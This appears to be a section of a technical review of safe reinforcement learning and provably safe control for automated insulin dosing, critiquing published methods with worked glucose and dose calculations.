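ESCADA and SALE-LTS treat each meal as a separate problem with one dose and one result. In daily life, patients often take a dose while the previous one is still working, so a dose that is safe at noon can be dangerous if taken an hour later. The algorithm then has to plan a sequence of doses.

### How doses stack

Insulin pumps track insulin on board, the part of earlier doses that has yet to act. The pump in *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* calculates this as if each dose wears off at a constant rate. If insulin acts for four hours, a dose of 10 U leaves 5 U on board after two hours, and the pump subtracts those 5 U from the next correction.

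Suppose the patient in the running example has a glucose of 232.5 mg/dl long after a meal. Lowering it to the target of 112.5 takes 120/30 = 4 U. An hour later, 1 U has acted and glucose is 202.5 mg/dl. A dose calculated from that reading alone would be another 3 U. Together with the 3 U still on board from the first dose, it would lower glucose by 180 mg/dl, to 22.5. The pump subtracts the insulin on board, so the second dose is zero and the first dose brings glucose down to the target.

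Doctors call this insulin stacking. Fear of it has limited the use of continuous glucose monitors in hospitals, according to Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues (2026), in *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring*. A monitor shows every high reading, and each one tempts staff to give more insulin.

An algorithm that knows only the current glucose level can't avoid stacking, because two patients at 140 mg/dl have very different prospects if one has no insulin on board and the other has 3 U. Mguni, Yang and colleagues, in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, add a variable z for the remaining effect of past doses:

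new z = ρ × old z + new dose

Here ρ is the share of the effect that remains after one time step. If ρ is 0.5 for a one-hour step, a dose of 4 U followed an hour later by 3 U gives z = 0.5 × 4 + 3 = 5 U. The paper proves that under this model z contains everything about past doses that matters for the future, so the algorithm doesn't need the full history.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

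A Markov decision process is a model of repeated decisions in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. For insulin dosing, the state could include glucose, insulin on board and the food still in the gut. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions and collects rewards to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Because the algorithm maximizes the total reward over time, it can learn to avoid a dose that helps now but does harm three hours later.

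One could discourage harm by subtracting a penalty from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this rarely gives a guarantee: an agent with a penalty of 100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects to earn more elsewhere. The usual alternative is a constrained Markov decision process, which keeps a separate account of costs:

maximize the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

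subject to: the expected value of C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … is at most d

Rₜ is the reward at step t, Cₜ the cost, and d the budget. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 give later steps less weight.

This constraint is much weaker than ESCADA's two-sided constraint because it caps only an average total. Suppose the cost is the undiscounted number of minutes below 70 mg/dl, and the budget is 57.6 minutes a day, or 4%. A policy that causes no low glucose on nine days out of ten and 9.6 hours of it on the tenth meets this budget exactly. Only a budget of zero rules out such days, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is practically always zero.

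### One budget or two

A designer must also decide whether time below the band and time above it should share a budget. Suppose each minute outside the band has a cost of one and the daily budget is 72 minutes, or 5% of the day. A policy that keeps a patient at 60 mg/dl for 72 minutes then has the same cost as one that keeps the patient at 200 mg/dl for 72 minutes, and both are within budget.

One way to treat low and high glucose differently is to penalize low glucose more heavily. The glycemic risk index, a measure in the trial protocol *Scale-up of the Diactive-1 mHealth program integrating tailored resistance training*, does this by multiplying the percentage of time below 54 mg/dl by 3.0, from 54 to 70 by 2.4, from 180 to 250 by 0.8, and above 250 by 1.6. The other way is to set separate limits on the time spent below and above the band, such as the clinical goals of less than 4% below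 and less than 25% above.

| Rule | 72 minutes at 60 mg/dl | 72 minutes at 200 mg/dl |
|---|---|---|
| One minute costs 1 | 72 | 72 |
| Glycemic risk index | 12 | 4 |
| Separate budgets | 14 minutes over the low budget | one fifth of the high budget |

A weighted cost still lets a policy trade one kind of harm for the other. With a cap of 12 on the index, a patient could spend 216 minutes at 200 mg/dl or 72 minutes at 60, so a policy that eliminated high glucose could use the whole allowance on low glucose. Separate budgets for high and low glucose prevent this trade and let a designer follow medical advice directly. For hospital patients, Olsen and colleagues recommend no time below 70 mg/dl but allow up to 25% of the time above 180.

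The mathematics for handling several budgets is well established. *CORMA* (2026) gives each constraint its own cost and budget, and *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also tracks how much of each budget remains. An action is available only if it is safe for every budget. For example, if a patient has 5 minutes left in the low-glucose budget, an action that would probably add 10 minutes of low glucose is unavailable, even if 260 minutes remain in the high-glucose budget.

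Budgets on glucose are harder to enforce than budgets on the algorithm's own actions. Mguni and colleagues can guarantee that a policy never exceeds a fixed number of interventions, because the amount each intervention uses up is known before the policy chooses it. How many minutes of low glucose a dose will cause depends on the patient's body and on chance, so they rely on a forecast.

### Eight algorithms on patients they had not seen

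A policy can also meet its budget during training and exceed it with a different patient. Kwon and colleagues tested how often this happens with eight algorithms for constrained problems:

- PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO put a price on cost. They maximize reward minus price times cost, and the price rises while the cost is over budget.
- CPO makes only small changes to the policy, each chosen so that the predicted cost stays within the budget. FOCOPS solves a similar problem with simpler calculations.
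- PCPO and CUP change the policy to raise the reward, then move it back toward policies that meet the budget.
- CRPO switches between raising the reward and lowering the cost.

Every five minutes, the policy recommends an insulin dose, a snack, both or neither. Because it can recommend food, it can raise glucose, which a dosing algorithm like ESCADA can't do. Background insulin runs at a fixed rate. For safety, the simulator rejects mealtime insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dl and allows at most eight doses a day.

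Kwon and colleagues trained nine policies per algorithm, one for each combination of age group (children, adolescents or adults) and diabetes category (type 1, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without a pump). They repeated the training so that each policy was trained with three random seeds in all. Each policy learned from a single virtual patient over five million steps, or more than 47 years of simulated time. They then tested it, without further learning, for a week at a time on the nine other patients in the same group.

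| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change in points | Average risk, training patient | Average risk, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
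| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

For seven algorithms, time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, and risk, which grades glucose readings by danger, rose by between a third and four fifths. PCPO's time in range did not fall, because it had never learned to control glucose in the patient it was trained on.

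The drop is large, though all seven stayed above the clinical goal of 70% in range. Training used only one patient, to imitate a clinic with little data, and a policy trained on a varied group might show a smaller drop.

The cost budget in training was also loose. Kwon and colleagues use one cost for both limits and weight low glucose more heavily. Under their formula, a steady reading of 50 mg/dl has a cost of 1.19 and one of 200 mg/dl has a cost of 0.14, while the budget is 100. If the budget applies to the plain sum over a training day, it allows seven hours at 50 mg/dl or the whole day at 200. The good results on the training patients therefore probably come more from the reward, which also favors low risk, than from the constraint.

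### A shield that forecasts glucose

Retraining a policy on each new patient would mean more trial and error on that patient. Kwon and colleagues instead leave the policy as it is and add a shield, a check at run time that discourages dangerous actions. It works as follows:

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dl, push the policy toward a rescue snack of about 15 g of carbohydrate and away from any insulin.
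2. If glucose is at least 80 mg/dl, list the few insulin doses to which the policy gives the highest probability, and pair each with every snack size.
3. Forecast the glucose path for each pair.
4. Penalize the pair if the lowest point of the path is below a raised floor of 80 mg/dl, or if the highest point is above a ceiling set somewhat below 180.
5. Draw an action from the adjusted probabilities. If the forecasts flag nothing, they change nothing.

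A separate rule discourages all but the smallest doses while glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dl.

The forecasts come from a neural network that has learned a set of typical glucose paths. It adapts to each patient without retraining by finding the weighted mix of these paths that best fits the patient's recent data. In the main accuracy test, its typical error over two hours was 4.4 mg/dl. Kwon and colleagues set the safety margin at about twice that, which raised the lower limit from 70 to 80 mg/dl.

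### What the guarantee covers

The margin allows a short proof. Let ε be the margin, and suppose that with probability at least 1 − α the forecast is never more than ε above the patient's true glucose during the forecast period. A pair that passes the lower check has a forecast of at least 70 + ε throughout. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − α,

true glucose ≥ forecast − ε ≥ (70 + ε) − ε = 70

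The upper limit works the same way. If the forecast is never more than ε below true glucose, again with probability at least 1 − α, and the ceiling is 180 − ε, then

true glucose ≤ forecast + ε ≤ (180 − ε) + ε = 180

Kwon and colleagues prove separate guarantees for the lower and upper limits. Each can fail with probability at most α, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 2α, even if the two kinds of error are not independent. Glucose therefore stays inside the whole band during the forecast period with probability at least 1 − 2α, or at least 90% when α = 0.05.

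The combined guarantee depends on α, and a margin of 10 mg/dl is too small for many of the patients. In a separate test on unseen patients, the average error was about 8 to 9 mg/dl for adults and adolescents with type 2 diabetes, 13 for adults with type 1, 16 for adolescents with type 1, 19 to 20 for children with type 2 and 30 for children with type 1. If the errors followed a normal distribution around zero, the forecast for an adult with type 1 would have about a 27% chance of being more than 10 mg/dl too high at any given moment. Since α has to cover the whole forecast period, it must be at least that large. The combined guarantee would then be at most 47% for adults with type 1 and, by the same calculation, at most 21% for children with type 1.

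A wider margin is more restrictive with two limits than with one, because it narrows the allowed range from both sides. A margin of 30 mg/dl on each side would leave only the range from 100 to 150 mg/dl, and an ordinary meal can take a patient outside it. A margin of 55 mg/dl on each side would leave no range at all.

A check can also pass an unsafe dose if its forecast is shorter than the time the insulin acts. Suppose insulin acts evenly over four hours and the forecast covers two. A patient at a steady 142.5 mg/dl who takes 4 U without eating would be at 82.5 after two hours, so the dose passes the check against the lower limit of 80. After four hours, glucose would be 22.5 mg/dl. Later checks could block more insulin but could not remove this dose, and the patient would need about 30 g of carbohydrate to stay above 80.

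The guarantee also doesn't cover a whole day. It allows a 10% chance of failure in every two-hour period, and the chances for the day's twelve periods sum to more than 1, so adding them gives no useful bound on the chance of a failure that day. Guaranteeing that glucose stays in the band for all time requires a different kind of proof.

### Where the shield departs from the proof

The proof covers only actions that pass the check, but the policy can still choose actions that fail it, because the shield only makes them less likely. The shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of a flagged action's probability and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If the policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%, a penalty of 5 reduces the dangerous dose's probability to about 6%, and a penalty of 10 reduces it to 0.04%. But if the dangerous dose starts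 at 99.9%, a penalty of 5 only reduces it to 87%.

Doses not on the list in step 2 get no forecast, and so no penalty. When the forecasts flag every pair on the list, the shield makes these unchecked doses more likely.

The penalty is also the same for both limits and for any size of violation. When glucose is already at 250 mg/dl, every forecast path starts above the upper limit, so the published rule flags every pair. A dose that would bring glucose down to 100 therefore gets the same penalty as one that would bring it down to 40. A larger penalty for predicted lows would distinguish the two doses.

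The forecast check is off when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dl. Kwon and colleagues leave this range to the policy, although it includes the lower limit, because they found that small amounts of noise there made the shield overreact and repeatedly recommend rescue snacks. A patient at 75 mg/dl with 1 U of insulin on board is heading for 45 mg/dl, and unless the policy recommends food, the shield does nothing until glucose is below 60 mg/dl. Other rules still discourage or reject most new insulin in this range, so the main danger is insulin the patient has already taken.

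For these reasons the theorem doesn't establish how safe the shielded policies are, and the evidence for them comes from the simulations.

### What the shield changed

The table shows how many points of time in range the shield added for new patients.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
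| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

The gains of 13 to 14 percentage points in the paper's abstract come from two algorithms in one type of diabetes. The average gain for type 1 was 4.5 points. Still, the shield helped in 22 of the 24 combinations, and with CPO it brought type 2 patients with a pump to 95% time in range. Each average comes from three training runs, so some are uncertain. With RCPO and the shield, the same patients spent 84% of the time in range, with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs.

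The shield can only adjust what the policy proposes, so it helped PCPO very little. When no pump was used, the shield also made glucose more variable for PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to rescue snacks, which raise glucose abruptly.

They also simulated patients who follow only half of the recommendations. Time in range with the shield fell from 83% to 81% under CPO and from 86% to 77% under CRPO. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the penalty that gave each algorithm its best result.

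### Fixed rules and swings between the limits

A forecast takes a lot of computing, so Kwon and colleagues also tried a shield with fixed rules, similar to those in commercial pumps:

- Below 70 mg/dl, force a 15 g snack and block insulin.
- Above 250 mg/dl, force a correction dose if less than 2 U are on board.
- Below 100 mg/dl and falling, block insulin.

Each rule is sensible when glucose is near the limit it is meant for, but together they can drive glucose back and forth. Suppose the patient in the running example is at 255 mg/dl with 1.5 U on board. The second rule allows a correction, and a calculator that ignores insulin on board recommends 4.75 U. The total of 6.25 U lowers glucose to 67.5 mg/dl, which triggers the first rule. Food takes time to act, so the rule might fire four times, at five-minute intervals, before glucose recovers. The patient would then have eaten 60 g of carbohydrate,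 which raises glucose by 120 mg/dl, to 187.5 mg/dl, above the band again.

Kwon and colleagues saw such swings in their simulations. The next table compares the two shields for type 1 patients. (Its averages come from the paper's appendix and differ slightly from those behind the gains above. The event rates are not shares of time.)

| Policy and shield | Time in range | Low events | High events | Average risk |
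|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag, no shield | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lag, forecasts | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |
| CPO, no shield | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO, forecasts | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |

The fixed rules prevented more lows than the forecasts did but led to many more highs. Average risk also rose with the fixed rules for both algorithms, even though it already counts low readings more heavily. The extra highs might be acceptable if only lows mattered, as in a hospital that allows no lows.

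Kwon and colleagues write that the forecasting shield reduced both lows and highs for every algorithm. Their figures for type 1 diabetes show fewer lows for all eight algorithms, but slightly more highs for four of them, including PPO-Lag.

The forecasting shield took roughly ten times as long to run as the fixed rules. This matters less for insulin than it would for a robot, because insulin dosing requires a decision only every five minutes.

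### Other systems that combine learning with a forecast

*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) presents TSODE, a system that chooses an insulin dose of up to 3 U every three minutes. It groups situations by glucose level and trend. During a 30-day learning period, it uses Thompson sampling to learn which dose earns the most reward in each group, and after that it uses the dose with the highest average reward.

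A neural network predicts glucose over the next 30 minutes for the proposed dose. TSODE subtracts a margin based on how far off past forecasts were, then checks that predicted glucose is not too low and not falling too fast. If the dose fails, the system searches for the largest smaller dose that passes, and gives no dose if it finds none.

This check protects only the lower limit, and TSODE skips it when glucose is high and rising. Skipping it then is risky because a large dose given during a rise can cause low glucose hours later. The 30-minute prediction window is also short. If insulin acts evenly over four hours, a 3 U dose lowers the example patient's glucose by only 11 mg/dl in that time, out of an eventual 90. Fixed limits on insulin on board add some protection.

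| Controller | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dl |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mealtime dose | 15.0% | 0% |
| Standard feedback controller | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| Forecasting with a simpler model | 75.9% | 23.1% |
| TSODE | 83.8% | 8.8% |

These are averages over virtual adults for 14 days. The abstract gives a time in range of 87.9%, but the results table and the conclusion give 83.75%. TSODE did much better than the other controllers, but they were weak baselines. By comparison, the bolus calculator in Cai and colleagues' tests kept virtual adults in range about 86% of the time with regular meals. Under TSODE, the virtual adults still spent more than two hours a day below 70 mg/dl, over twice the clinical goal. A single limit on total time outside the band would hide this, since the total of 16% looks acceptable.

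In *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) address the harder task of controlling glucose when the system isn't told about meals. Their system simulates 30 possible half-hour sequences of doses, discards those that lead to dangerous glucose levels, and follows the best of the rest. The paper defines dangerous levels inconsistently. One passage gives only a lower limit of 54 mg/dl, while another gives a lower limit of 70 mg/dl and an upper limit of 250 mg/dl.

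If no sequence is safe, a fallback formula multiplies the policy's dose by a factor that depends on glucose and its trend. Except at night, when it is reduced, the factor is 0.8 for a steady glucose of 90 mg/dl and about 2.3 for a steady 255 mg/dl. A fallback has to be able to both raise and lower the dose to keep glucose between two limits, but raising it here could cause stacking because the formula doesn't account for insulin on board. Virtual adults spent 72.5% of the time in range, 2.5 percentage points more than with the same method without these additions.

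The best simulated result comes from Mguni and colleagues, whose system kept glucose in range 90.9% of the time, with no time below range. A policy that did not decide separately whether to act reached 64.7%. Both had the same forecasting shield and the same information about past doses (the variable z), so neither the shield nor z can explain the difference.

These systems cannot be ranked by their percentages because their tests used different meals, patients and simulators. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reports a pilot trial that gives a more realistic benchmark. Glucose was in range 86.1% of the time and below 70 mg/dl 1.9% of the time with a controller based on a neural network, compared with 87.5% and 1.8% with an established controller that plans doses using a model of the patient.

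## Proving that glucose never leaves the band

The failure chances of a forecast-based shield add up over time, but control engineers can avoid this by proving a property called forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in it stays in it forever. The proof doesn't have to predict the system's path, because glucose can only leave the band by crossing an edge. It is enough to show that glucose is always falling at 180 mg/dl and always rising at 70.

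A controller could enforce the upper limit alone by always running the pump at full speed, or the lower limit alone by keeping the pump off. Enforcing both is harder because insulin given near the upper limit may still be working when glucose reaches the lower one. The invariant set therefore has to account for the insulin in the body as well as glucose. *Towards Hypoglycemia Prediction and Avoidance for Type 1 Diabetic Patients* computes the largest such set for the lower limit alone, so that a patient who starts inside it and receives only background insulin never gets hypoglycemia.

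### The Glycemic Safety Tube

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, present an insulin pump controller with a proof for both edges. The patient doesn't have to announce meals. The proof uses the Bergman minimal model, which has three equations:

change in glucose = −S × (glucose − basal glucose) − X × glucose + D

change in X = −P₂ × X + P₃ × I

change in I = −n × (I + basal insulin) + u/V

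All changes are per minute. D is the glucose coming in from meals. X is insulin action, the share of glucose that insulin removes each minute beyond the effect of background insulin. I is the insulin in the blood above its basal level, u is the pump rate, and V is the volume the insulin spreads through. Basal glucose is the level where glucose settles with only background insulin, and the first term pulls glucose back toward it. The average values are S = 0.028, P₂ = 0.025, P₃ = 0.000013, n = 5/54 and V = 12 liters.

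The pump affects glucose only through I and then X, so the controller works backward from glucose to the pump:

1. It sets a reference for insulin action. The reference is zero up to 125 mg/dl, the middle of the band, and rises to a maximum K at 180.
2. It sets a reference for insulin in the blood, which rises with the shortfall in insulin action.
3. It sets the pump rate, which rises from zero to the pump's maximum with the shortfall in blood insulin.

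The errors in steps 2 and 3 must each stay inside a funnel, a limit that shrinks over time from p to q:

largest allowed error at time t = q + (p − q) × e^(−μt)

For example, with p = 0.003, q = 0.001 and μ = 0.02 per minute, the limit on the error in insulin action falls to 0.0016 after an hour.

The proof starts with blood insulin. Suppose its error reaches the edge of the funnel for the first time. To get there, the error must have been moving outward. But at the edge the pump is either at full speed or off, and the paper's conditions guarantee that the error then moves inward. This is a contradiction, so the error never reaches the edge. The same argument then works for insulin action, and finally for glucose.

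### The ceiling condition

Suppose glucose reaches 180 mg/dl for the first time. The reference for insulin action is then K. The true action can be lower by the tracking error, at most p, and by the error in estimating X, at most Δ. It is therefore at least K − p − Δ. For a patient with a basal glucose of 80 mg/dl, as in the paper's example,

change in glucose ≤ −S × 100 − (K − p − Δ) × 180 + largest D

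The proof ignores the first term, which only helps. Glucose must be falling at the ceiling if

(K − p − Δ) × 180 > largest D

Singh and colleagues don't give values for K or the largest D. Suppose meals add at most 5 mg/dl per minute, which in the running example means absorbing 2.5 g of carbohydrate per minute. Then K − p − Δ must be above 5/180 = 0.028. If the two errors add up to 0.003, K must be above 0.031.

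The pump limits how high K can be. Its maximum of 144 milliunits per minute adds 12 milliunits per liter per minute, and the body clears insulin at that rate when its concentration is about 130 milliunits per liter. That concentration sustains an insulin action of 0.000013/0.025 × 130 = 0.067, which removes 12 mg/dl of glucose per minute at the ceiling. With these parameters, the proof can't cover a meal that adds glucose faster than that for any K.

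### What protects the floor

At 70 mg/dl the controller can only stop the pump. Glucose rises again because the body pulls it back toward the basal level, at 0.028 × 10 = 0.28 mg/dl per minute. The remaining insulin action must remove less than this:

(p + Δ) × 70 < 0.28, so p + Δ < 0.004

This condition can hold only if basal glucose is above the floor. With a basal level of 70 mg/dl, the body's pull at the floor would be zero. With a basal level of 120 mg/dl, the errors could be five times as large.

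Insulin action can fall only by wearing off. Even if all the insulin in the blood disappeared at once, insulin action would take almost two hours to fall from 0.067, which the pump can sustain, to 0.004. The paper therefore includes a condition that insulin action can fall as fast as its reference changes. Near the bottom of its range, insulin action falls by at most P₂ × q per minute, which is less than 0.025 × 0.004 = 0.0001 because q is smaller than p.

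That limit conflicts with the ceiling condition. If a meal adds 5 mg/dl per minute, glucose can rise from 125 to 180 in about half an hour. The reference would have to rise from zero to at least 0.028 in that time, but the condition allows a rise of only about 0.003. The paper's conditions therefore can't all hold for such a meal with the average parameters and a basal glucose of 80. For meals that add less than 2.8 mg/dl per minute, the body's own pull keeps this patient below the ceiling on background insulin alone. The theorem is correct, but it adds little for the average patient. (The proof needs the limit only when the reference falls, so a less strict version might cover more meals.)

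### The simulations

Singh and colleagues simulated two patients over three days with ten unannounced meals. The second patient was three times as sensitive to insulin as the controllers' models assumed.

| Controller | Average patient: time in range | Average patient: highest glucose | Sensitive patient: time in range | Sensitive patient: highest glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glycemic Safety Tube | 100% | 170 mg/dl | 100% | 166 mg/dl |
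| Planning with a linear model | 100% | 177 mg/dl | 100% | 171 mg/dl |
| Planning with a nonlinear model | 96.5% | 198 mg/dl | 96.7% | 198 mg/dl |
| Standard feedback with a safety filter | 96.9% | 193 mg/dl | 98.5% | 185 mg/dl |
| Sliding mode control | 96.3% | 192 mg/dl | 64.1% | 189 mg/dl |

Planning with a linear model also kept both patients' glucose in the band, but it came with no proof and took hundreds of times as long to compute each decision. The Safety Tube kept glucose in the band in 300 further runs that varied the patients, the meals or both. These tests provide little evidence about the lower limit, because glucose never fell below its basal level of 80 mg/dl in either of the two patients.

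All of these simulations used the same model as the proof. Singh and colleagues then tried the controller, without retuning, on six patients in a more detailed simulator with 13 state variables. Over a day with three meals, every patient's glucose exceeded the ceiling of 180 mg/dl, on average for 6.6% of the time, or about an hour and a half. Three of the six exceeded it briefly even without eating. No patient went below 70 mg/dl. The Bergman equations assume that insulin enters the blood directly, but a real pump delivers it under the skin, so it reaches the blood later. Singh and colleagues say a future version should include this delay and the delay in glucose readings.

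### One inequality for each limit

Control barrier functions are a more general way to prove forward invariance. A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The controller may take any action for which

change in h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number called the gain. Far from the edge h may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all. A band needs two barrier functions, glucose − 70 and 180 − glucose, and together they require

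−α × (glucose − 70) ≤ change in glucose ≤ α × (180 − glucose)

With α = 0.02 and glucose at 170 mg/dl, glucose may fall by up to 2 mg/dl per minute but rise by only 0.2. A safety filter replaces a controller's proposed action with the closest one that satisfies both inequalities.

The permitted range of changes is always α × 110 mg/dl per minute wide, so a controller that can produce any change can always satisfy both inequalities. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) proves this for systems with several outputs, each with its own band, assuming that actions are unlimited in both directions.

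Unknown disturbances can make the two inequalities incompatible. Suppose insulin worked instantly and lowered glucose by v mg/dl per minute, while a meal added between 0 and 3 mg/dl per minute. The controller doesn't know the exact amount, so it must satisfy the ceiling inequality for 3 and the floor inequality for 0. With α = 0.02 and glucose at 150 mg/dl, this gives

3 − v ≤ 0.02 × 30, so v ≥ 2.4

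−v ≥ −0.02 × 80, so v ≤ 1.6

No dose satisfies both, although glucose is well inside the band. Raising α to 0.03 changes the limits to 2.1 and 2.4, and any v between them is admissible. In general, α times the width of the band must be at least the range of the disturbance, so a narrower band needs a higher α. But at 180 mg/dl, v must be at least 3 whatever α is, so if the pump can achieve only 2, no dose is admissible.

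*Feasibility of multiple robust control barrier functions for bounding box constraints* (Spiller, Isbono and Schitz, 2025) derives a similar condition for systems in which the action changes the trend and not the level, which is closer to how insulin works. The condition uses something like a car's braking distance. Suppose glucose is falling by 2 mg/dl per minute and the controller can slow the fall by at most 0.05 mg/dl per minute each minute. Glucose will drop another 2²/(2 × 0.05) = 40 mg/dl before it stops falling, so with a lower limit of 70 mg/dl, a patient is safe only at 110 mg/dl or above. The invariant set is therefore smaller than the band.

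### Learning inside a proven envelope

A proof of invariance can also protect a learning algorithm while it explores. The designer builds a simple safe controller and proves that it keeps the system inside a set of states called the envelope. The learner may then try any action while the system is well inside the envelope, provided the safe controller takes over at the edge.

A sudden takeover causes a problem for learning. Once the safe controller replaces the learner's action, the outcome no longer depends on what the learner proposed, so the learner gets little information about how to improve. AutoSafe, a method from Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, blends the two actions instead:

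action = (1 − λ) × learned action + λ × safe action

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1)

Here m is the safety margin, which is 1 well inside the envelope and 0 at its edge. AutoSafe learns the number p, which is unrelated to the funnel's p. At the edge, λ is 1 whatever the value of p, so the safe controller has full control. Halfway to the edge, λ is 0.38 if p = 1 and 0.08 if p = 5. A higher p gives the learner more control until the system is close to the edge.

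One of the test tasks is insulin dosing in the Bergman model. The table gives averages over five training runs. Higher returns (closer to zero) are better.

| Method | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without protection | −155.0 | 24.4 |
| Filter with barrier functions | −143.4 | 13.4 |
| Sudden takeover by the safe controller | −124.0 | 0 |
| AutoSafe | −131.2 | 0 |

AutoSafe and the sudden takeover both prevented all violations, and the sudden takeover had a slightly better return. Blending had an advantage in harder tasks, such as flying a simulated drone, where AutoSafe had no violations and a far higher return. The filter with barrier functions often found no admissible action near the edge of the safe set. Cao and colleagues say more tuning might have helped.

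Staying within the band means little medically, because the band in this task runs from 10 to 1,000 mg/dl. A patient at 20 mg/dl would be within the limits but in mortal danger. The reward favors healthier levels, but the proof doesn't guarantee them.

The method would also be more restrictive in the usual band. The envelope is an ellipsoid centered on a resting glucose of 138 mg/dl, so it extends equally far above and below that level. With a ceiling of 180 mg/dl, it could extend at most 42 mg/dl each way, down to 96 mg/dl, and the safe controller would take over long before glucose neared the floor. Cao and colleagues also compute the envelope from a linear approximation of the model, so the proof depends on how accurate that approximation is.

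### The price of a guarantee for all time

Unlike ESCADA, the Safety Tube needs neither a safe starting dose for each meal nor trial doses. Its theorem holds for unlimited time. But the designer must know the form of the equations, a range for each parameter, and bounds on every disturbance and error.

Some of these bounds are doubtful for a real patient. The model includes meals, which add glucose, but no outside disturbance that removes it. Exercise can lower glucose, and at the floor an extra loss of only 0.28 mg/dl per minute would cancel the body's own tendency to raise it. The bounds on estimation error are set at three standard deviations, as calculated by a statistical filter, and normally distributed errors exceed that about 0.3% of the time. The proof also calculates the reference for insulin action from true glucose. If the monitor reads 10 mg/dl too low at the ceiling, the controller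 will set a lower reference than the proof assumes.

A designer who can't bound the disturbances can settle for a probabilistic guarantee. Shmarov, Bartocci and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, use fast simulation to search for a controller, then a slower, rigorous method to check that its probability of staying safe is above a chosen threshold. One of their test cases is an artificial pancreas. The method allows random disturbances and unbounded, normally distributed measurement noise, but it still needs a model of the patient, and its guarantee covers only a limited period.

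Even with a perfect model, insulin can't keep glucose in the band after every meal. Townsend, Seron and Goodwin (2017), in *Characterisation of Optimal Responses to Pulse Inputs in the Bergman Minimal Model*, show that some peak after a meal is unavoidable if glucose must stay above a floor, and they calculate the timing and size of the single insulin pulse that minimizes the peak. Townsend, Seron and Magdelaine (2022), in *Optimal Responses to Constrained Bolus Inputs to Models of T1D*, extend the analysis to a second model. Once the pulse is optimal, lowering the peak any further causes hypoglycemia. If the lowest possible peak for a meal is above 180 mg/dl, no single pulse can keep glucose in the band, and the patient would have to eat less or spread the meal out.
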